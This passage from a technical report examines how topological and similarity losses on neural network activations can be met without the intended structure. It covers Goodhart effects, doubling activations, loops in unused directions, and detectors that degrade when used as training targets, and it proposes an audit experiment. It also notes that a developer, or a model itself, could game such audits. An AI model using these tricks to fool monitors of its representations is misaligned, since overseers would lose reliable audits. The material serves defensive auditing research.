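The developer should also release matching models trained with $\lambda=0$ and report simple measures for both versions, such as average vector length, average pairwise distance and the spread in each direction. Without these, an auditor cannot tell whether the loss changed the topology or only the scale. A good score on the quantity that training optimised may show only that the optimiser worked, so the developer should also provide access to the activations if possible. The auditor can then use new inputs and summaries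 that the loss did not target.

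## Whether a topological target can be met without the intended structure

A topological loss is a proxy for what the designer wants. Someone who rewards a persistent loop in a modular-addition network, for example, presumably wants the network to arrange the numbers in a ring and use the ring to add. But training can also raise the persistence by scaling up every activation or by forming a ring with the numbers in a useless order. An auditor who later relies on the score needs to know how well it still indicates the intended structure, even if nobody meant to mislead.

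### When a measure becomes a target

This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the more familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, each of which could affect a topological loss:

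- **Regressional.** A score reflects both the goal and noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects noise. If a developer trains nine networks and keeps the one with the most persistent loop, some of its lead is luck.
- **Extremal.** A link between score and goal may fail outside the range in which researchers observed it. Loops with a persistence of 0.5 may accompany generalisation in ordinary networks, but a loss could push the persistence to 1.5.
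- **Causal.** An intervention can change the score by a route that bypasses the goal, such as multiplying every activation by two.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A developer who wants a model to pass an audit could choose a loss that produces the shape the auditor looks for.

Gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss, so it can meet a topological target by accident, without the intended structure. Only adversarial effects involve intent, and in principle the model itself could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimised against a learned score, describes this as beyond the ability of its own models but plausible for more capable ones.

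Optimising an imperfect score can still improve the intended goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and model optimisation as keeping only cases with $M$ above a threshold $m$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with variances 1 and 0.25, the average value of $G$ among the remaining cases is about $0.8m$ for large $m$. Raising the threshold therefore increases this average, although the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among these cases falls towards zero.

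In another of their examples, extreme discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. For one setting of the tail, doubling a large threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. A reward for persistence resembles this example in that activations can grow without limit, while the order of a ring cannot improve once it is perfect. The analogy is loose, because training follows a gradient rather than selecting from a fixed distribution.

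### Different clouds with the same diagram

A representation can meet a topological target without the intended structure because many different point clouds share the same persistence diagram. Points on a line are the simplest example. Their only finite features are connected components, which merge when the scale reaches the gap between them, so reordering the gaps can change the cloud without changing the diagram.

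| Points | Gaps in order | All distances | Groups at scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | {0, 1, 3} and {6} |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | {0} and {3, 4, 6} |
| 0, 1, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | {0, 1} and {4, 6} |

All three clouds have $H_0$ deaths at 1, 2 and 3 and no loops. The diagram shows that two groups remain at scale 2.5, but not whether they are two pairs or a group of three and an outlier. For ten points on a line with nine different gaps, there are 181,440 arrangements with the same diagram, counting mirror images as one.

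The ambiguity remains even when loops are included. In the four-point example, moving D from $(0,4.5)$ to $(-1.32,2.74)$ swaps the lengths of CD and DA and shortens BD from 5.408 to 5.116. The finite $H_0$ deaths are still 3, 3.041 and 4, and the loop still exists from 4.5 to 5.

Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, study how large the set of clouds with the same diagrams is. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and let $k$ be the number of different finite births and deaths in all the diagrams, including 0. For almost every cloud, the set of clouds with the same diagrams has a dimension of at least

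$$nd-k+1,$$

and this dimension can never exceed $nd-n+1$. The dimension counts the independent ways to move the points without changing the diagrams, including shifts and rotations of the whole cloud.

For the four points in the plane, $k=6$, so the lower bound is 3. Shifts and rotations account for all three, and no other small movement leaves the diagrams unchanged. If the layer has a third unit, the bound rises to 7, but shifts and rotations in space account for only six. The seventh movement is a fold along AC, which shortens BD.

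Wide layers leave the activations far more freedom. In a layer of 4,096 units, the 31,125 distances between 250 activations can all vary independently. If the diagrams contain 249 finite $H_0$ deaths and 240 loops, they fix at most 729 of these distances, and small changes to the other 30,396 do not affect the diagrams.

In the plane, the diagrams sometimes determine the whole cloud, up to shifts, rotations and reflections. Beers and colleagues prove this for almost every cloud whose critical edges form a globally rigid graph, meaning one whose edge lengths determine the figure up to the same movements. The four-point cloud's graph is not globally rigid, because reflecting B across AC preserves the lengths of all five critical edges but changes the length of BD.

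A rigid figure of 250 points needs at least 497 edges in the plane and 744 in three dimensions, so the 729 critical edges of the larger example might suffice in the plane but could not in three dimensions. In a talk on the same results, *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, Theran (2026) lists two open questions: which clouds have a globally rigid graph, and whether the diagrams can determine a cloud whose graph is not globally rigid.

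A loop can also involve very few of the inputs. *Generic families of finite metric spaces with identical or trivial 1-dimensional persistence* (Kurlin, 2022) proves that a cloud can gain any number of suitably placed points without changing its $H_1$ diagram. For example, points added to the four-point cloud at $(-1,-1)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(-3,-3)$ and so on form a tail that leads away from A. Every long edge between the tail and the other points enters together with a triangle that fills the loop the edge closes. The only loop is still the one from 4.5 to 5, however long the tail is. A loss on the most persistent loop could therefore reach its target with only four of 250 inputs forming the loop and the other 246 lying in a straight line.

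### Labels, scale and unused directions

A persistence diagram does not record which activation belongs to which input. For modular addition with $p=197$, the useful rings are those in which adding a fixed number rotates every number by the same angle. Counting mirror images as one, 98 of the $196!/2$ possible circular orders have this property. If the 197 positions stay the same, the loop's persistence is identical for every order.

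The same problem arises with classes, because the target can be met even when they are mixed. Suppose two inputs of one class have activations at 0 and 1 on a line, and two of another class have activations at 10 and 11. If the activations at 1 and 10 change places, each cluster contains one input from each class, but the $H_0$ deaths of the whole cloud are still 1, 1 and 9. Measuring each class separately reveals the swap, since the only finite death in each class rises from 1 to 10.

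Scaling up the activations is an even easier way to meet the target. Doubling them all in the four-point example raises the loop's persistence from 0.5 to 1, as much as turning the figure into a rectangle does. Doubling is easier because the next layer can cancel it, whereas the rectangle changes what that layer receives and may harm the task.

A network can also form the wanted shape in directions that do not affect its output. Suppose the next layer uses only the first coordinate of the four points. It receives 0 for A and D and 3 for B and C. It would receive the same values if the second coordinate of every point were zero, so the loop in the activations has no effect on the prediction.

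A measurement can likewise stay the same when the data change greatly. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) took brain recordings of people imagining movements and applied a standard correction for differences between people. The correction reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying who had produced a recording from 96% to 5%, which is chance level. But the distances between each person's average recordings for different movements changed only by rounding error. Notaro and colleagues prove that the correction can never change these distances, so they could not have shown whether it made people's representations more alike.

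### Targets met only on the training inputs

A network can fit a shape to its training inputs that new inputs do not share, just as it can memorise labels. Notaro and colleagues show mathematically that the same smooth map can send several people's sets of averages to a single target configuration, even when the sets have different internal distances. The averages then agree perfectly across people, but this does not constrain where the map sends other recordings.

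They also trained networks with an extra loss that rewarded similarity between people's representations, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Training raised CKA within batches, but on held-out recordings, agreement between people fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the loss weight rose from 0 to 30. Random seeds accounted for more than half of the variance in these measures, so the fall may be noise, but there was no sign of the intended improvement.

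Notaro and colleagues compared agreement with a ceiling, an estimate of how reliably the recordings reveal the structure that people share. Both fell, but the ceiling fell more, so the gap between them shrank by 0.057 and the result seemed to improve. A topological score divided by a baseline could mislead in the same way, so an auditor should check the score and the baseline separately.

These experiments did not use persistent homology. For topological losses, the best evidence suggests the opposite. Hofer and colleagues found that the $H_0$ deaths of test images roughly followed those of training images. That result concerns connectivity within classes in small image classifiers and may not extend to loops or language models.

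### How far better measurements help

A designer can rule out many of these unintended solutions by measuring more than one diagram of raw activations, though no single precaution rules out all of them.

If a cloud is normalised by dividing it by its overall size, doubling the cloud no longer changes the loop's persistence. However, a single activation may control the size, depending on how it is measured. For the four points, dividing the loop's persistence by the largest distance in the cloud gives 0.092. Adding a fifth activation at $(-60,-80)$ leaves the loop unchanged but raises the largest distance to 105, so the normalised persistence falls to 0.005. One outlier could therefore reduce a penalty on normalised loops by 95%. Average distances are less sensitive to outliers, but no rescaling can reveal a change in the order of the points around a ring.

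Separate diagrams for each class detect swaps between classes, but not whether the classes overlap. If the second class moves from 10 and 11 to 0.5 and 1.5, each class still has a single finite death at 1. The diagram of the combined cloud does change, so the designer needs both. Neither kind of diagram changes when two inputs of the same class exchange activations, which matters if the class has subgroups that the network should keep apart.

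*Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (2018) concludes that telling shapes apart reliably requires more than a single persistence diagram. One option is to add geometric information such as curvature. *Curvature of point clouds through principal component analysis* (2021) presents two sets of points with similar diagrams but quite different distributions of curvature. Another option, studied in *Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* (2021), is to compute diagrams for all small subsets of the cloud. For subsets of two points, this amounts to listing the distance between every pair of points, which distinguishes all three clouds in the table.

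For almost every cloud, the list of all distances determines the shape completely. There are exceptions, such as

$$\{0,1,3,5,6,8,12,13,15\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{0,1,3,7,8,10,12,13,15\},$$

which have the same 36 distances and the same persistence diagrams although neither is a shifted or reflected copy of the other. Exact coincidences of this kind should be rare in practice. The more important limitation is that even a complete description of the shape leaves out which input is where. Comparing distances between named inputs solves this, but only if the designer can supply the correct distances.

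Testing on held-out inputs exposes a shape that the network has fitted only to its training data, but it misses ways of meeting the target that generalise, such as doubling every activation or placing a loop in unused directions, because these affect new inputs in the same way.

If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, the designer can use the distance $\lVert W(z_u-z_v)\rVert$ instead of $\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert$. This removes directions that don't affect that layer's output and cancels the doubling trick. The loop may still disappear at a later layer, so the best check is to change the loop and see what happens to the final output.

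Combining these measurements leaves far fewer unintended solutions, which is the best reason to think that a topological target can remain informative. However, if training optimises every measurement, they all become targets. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several imperfect measures into a more robust one, but leave this to future work, along with developing audit metrics that are hard to game. A simple precaution is to keep at least one measurement out of both the loss and the choice of the final model.

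### Deliberate manipulation

CKA is a related measure, though not a topological one, and work on it shows how little a score can depend on a network's function once someone optimises the score directly. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, moving the activation of a single input can lower the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of activations from its maximum to almost zero, while the classes remain just as separable. Researchers have also modified several layers of a network to reach CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the network did.

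Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from 400 topological features computed from persistence diagrams, with 80–85% accuracy. They then used gradients to change images so that the classifier would give a chosen wrong answer. In one case, two one-pixel holes were enough to change its answer from 4 to 8. The attack succeeded on 25.2% of 1,000 images, compared with 100% for two ordinary networks. Topological features may be harder to manipulate, but the low success rate could also reflect the sparse gradients of persistence diagrams, which make any optimisation slow. The attack also changed input images rather than a network's activations.

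### Evidence from safety-relevant models

There is almost no direct evidence on topological losses in safety-relevant models. Pan and colleagues trained language models with a topological loss during alignment. The cosine measure they optimised rose, but they did not test whether the structure it was meant to represent was also present. The 2026 survey by Carrière and colleagues covers regularisation at length but has no section on audits or gaming. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a safety-relevant model on a topological target and then checks whether the topology still predicts the model's behaviour.

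More generally, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fixed activation-based detectors soon stopped measuring the intended property when used as training targets, but that continuously refitted detectors did better and the property remained detectable.

### An experiment that would test the question

Modular addition is a good first test, because researchers know what the intended structure looks like. In ordinary training, as Tang and colleagues found, a prominent loop distinguishes networks that have learned to add from those that have only memorised scrambled labels. The experiment would check whether it still does so when a loss rewards it:

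1. Train 80 small networks with $p=197$, 20 in each of four groups. Two groups have correct labels and two have scrambled ones. In one group of each kind, add a loss that rewards the most persistent loop in a chosen hidden layer.
2. Apply the loss only to training examples. Afterwards, measure the cloud of 197 held-out examples, one for each possible answer.
3. Record the loop's persistence before and after normalisation, and whether the answers follow a useful order around the ring.
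4. Remove the plane that contains the ring from the activations and record the loss of accuracy on the training examples. Compare this with removing a random plane that contains the same amount of variation.
5. For each measurement, calculate how well it separates networks with correct labels from those with scrambled labels, once with the topological loss and once without it.

For the order around the ring, let $\varphi_j$ be the angle of activation $j$ and $c_j$ the correct answer. A suitable score is

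$$R=\max_{1\le k\le 196}\left|\frac1{197}\sum_{j=1}^{197}e^{\,i(\varphi_j-2\pi kc_j/197)}\right|.$$

It equals 1 for a perfectly ordered ring and is about 0.17 for a ring in random order.

An AUC can measure the separation in step 5, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Without the topological loss, the persistence should have an AUC near 1. If adding the loss lowers the AUC towards 0.5 because networks with scrambled labels also form a loop, training has met the target without the intended structure. With 20 networks of each kind, an uninformative measurement would give an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09, so a large fall would be easy to detect. If $R$ or the removal test keeps a high AUC, it would be a useful safeguard. Repeating the experiment at several values of $\lambda$ would show whether the persistence becomes uninformative gradually or suddenly.

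*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes judging measures of representations by whether they respond to important changes but not to unimportant ones. The experiment should therefore include copies of each network with the activations doubled and the weights adjusted to compensate. These copies behave identically, so a sound audit should give them the same result.

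A second stage could use trojaned and clean image classifiers, for which Zheng and colleagues already have a topological detector. Researchers would train both kinds with a topological regulariser intended only to improve accuracy, then compare the detector's AUC on these networks with its AUC on networks trained without the regulariser.
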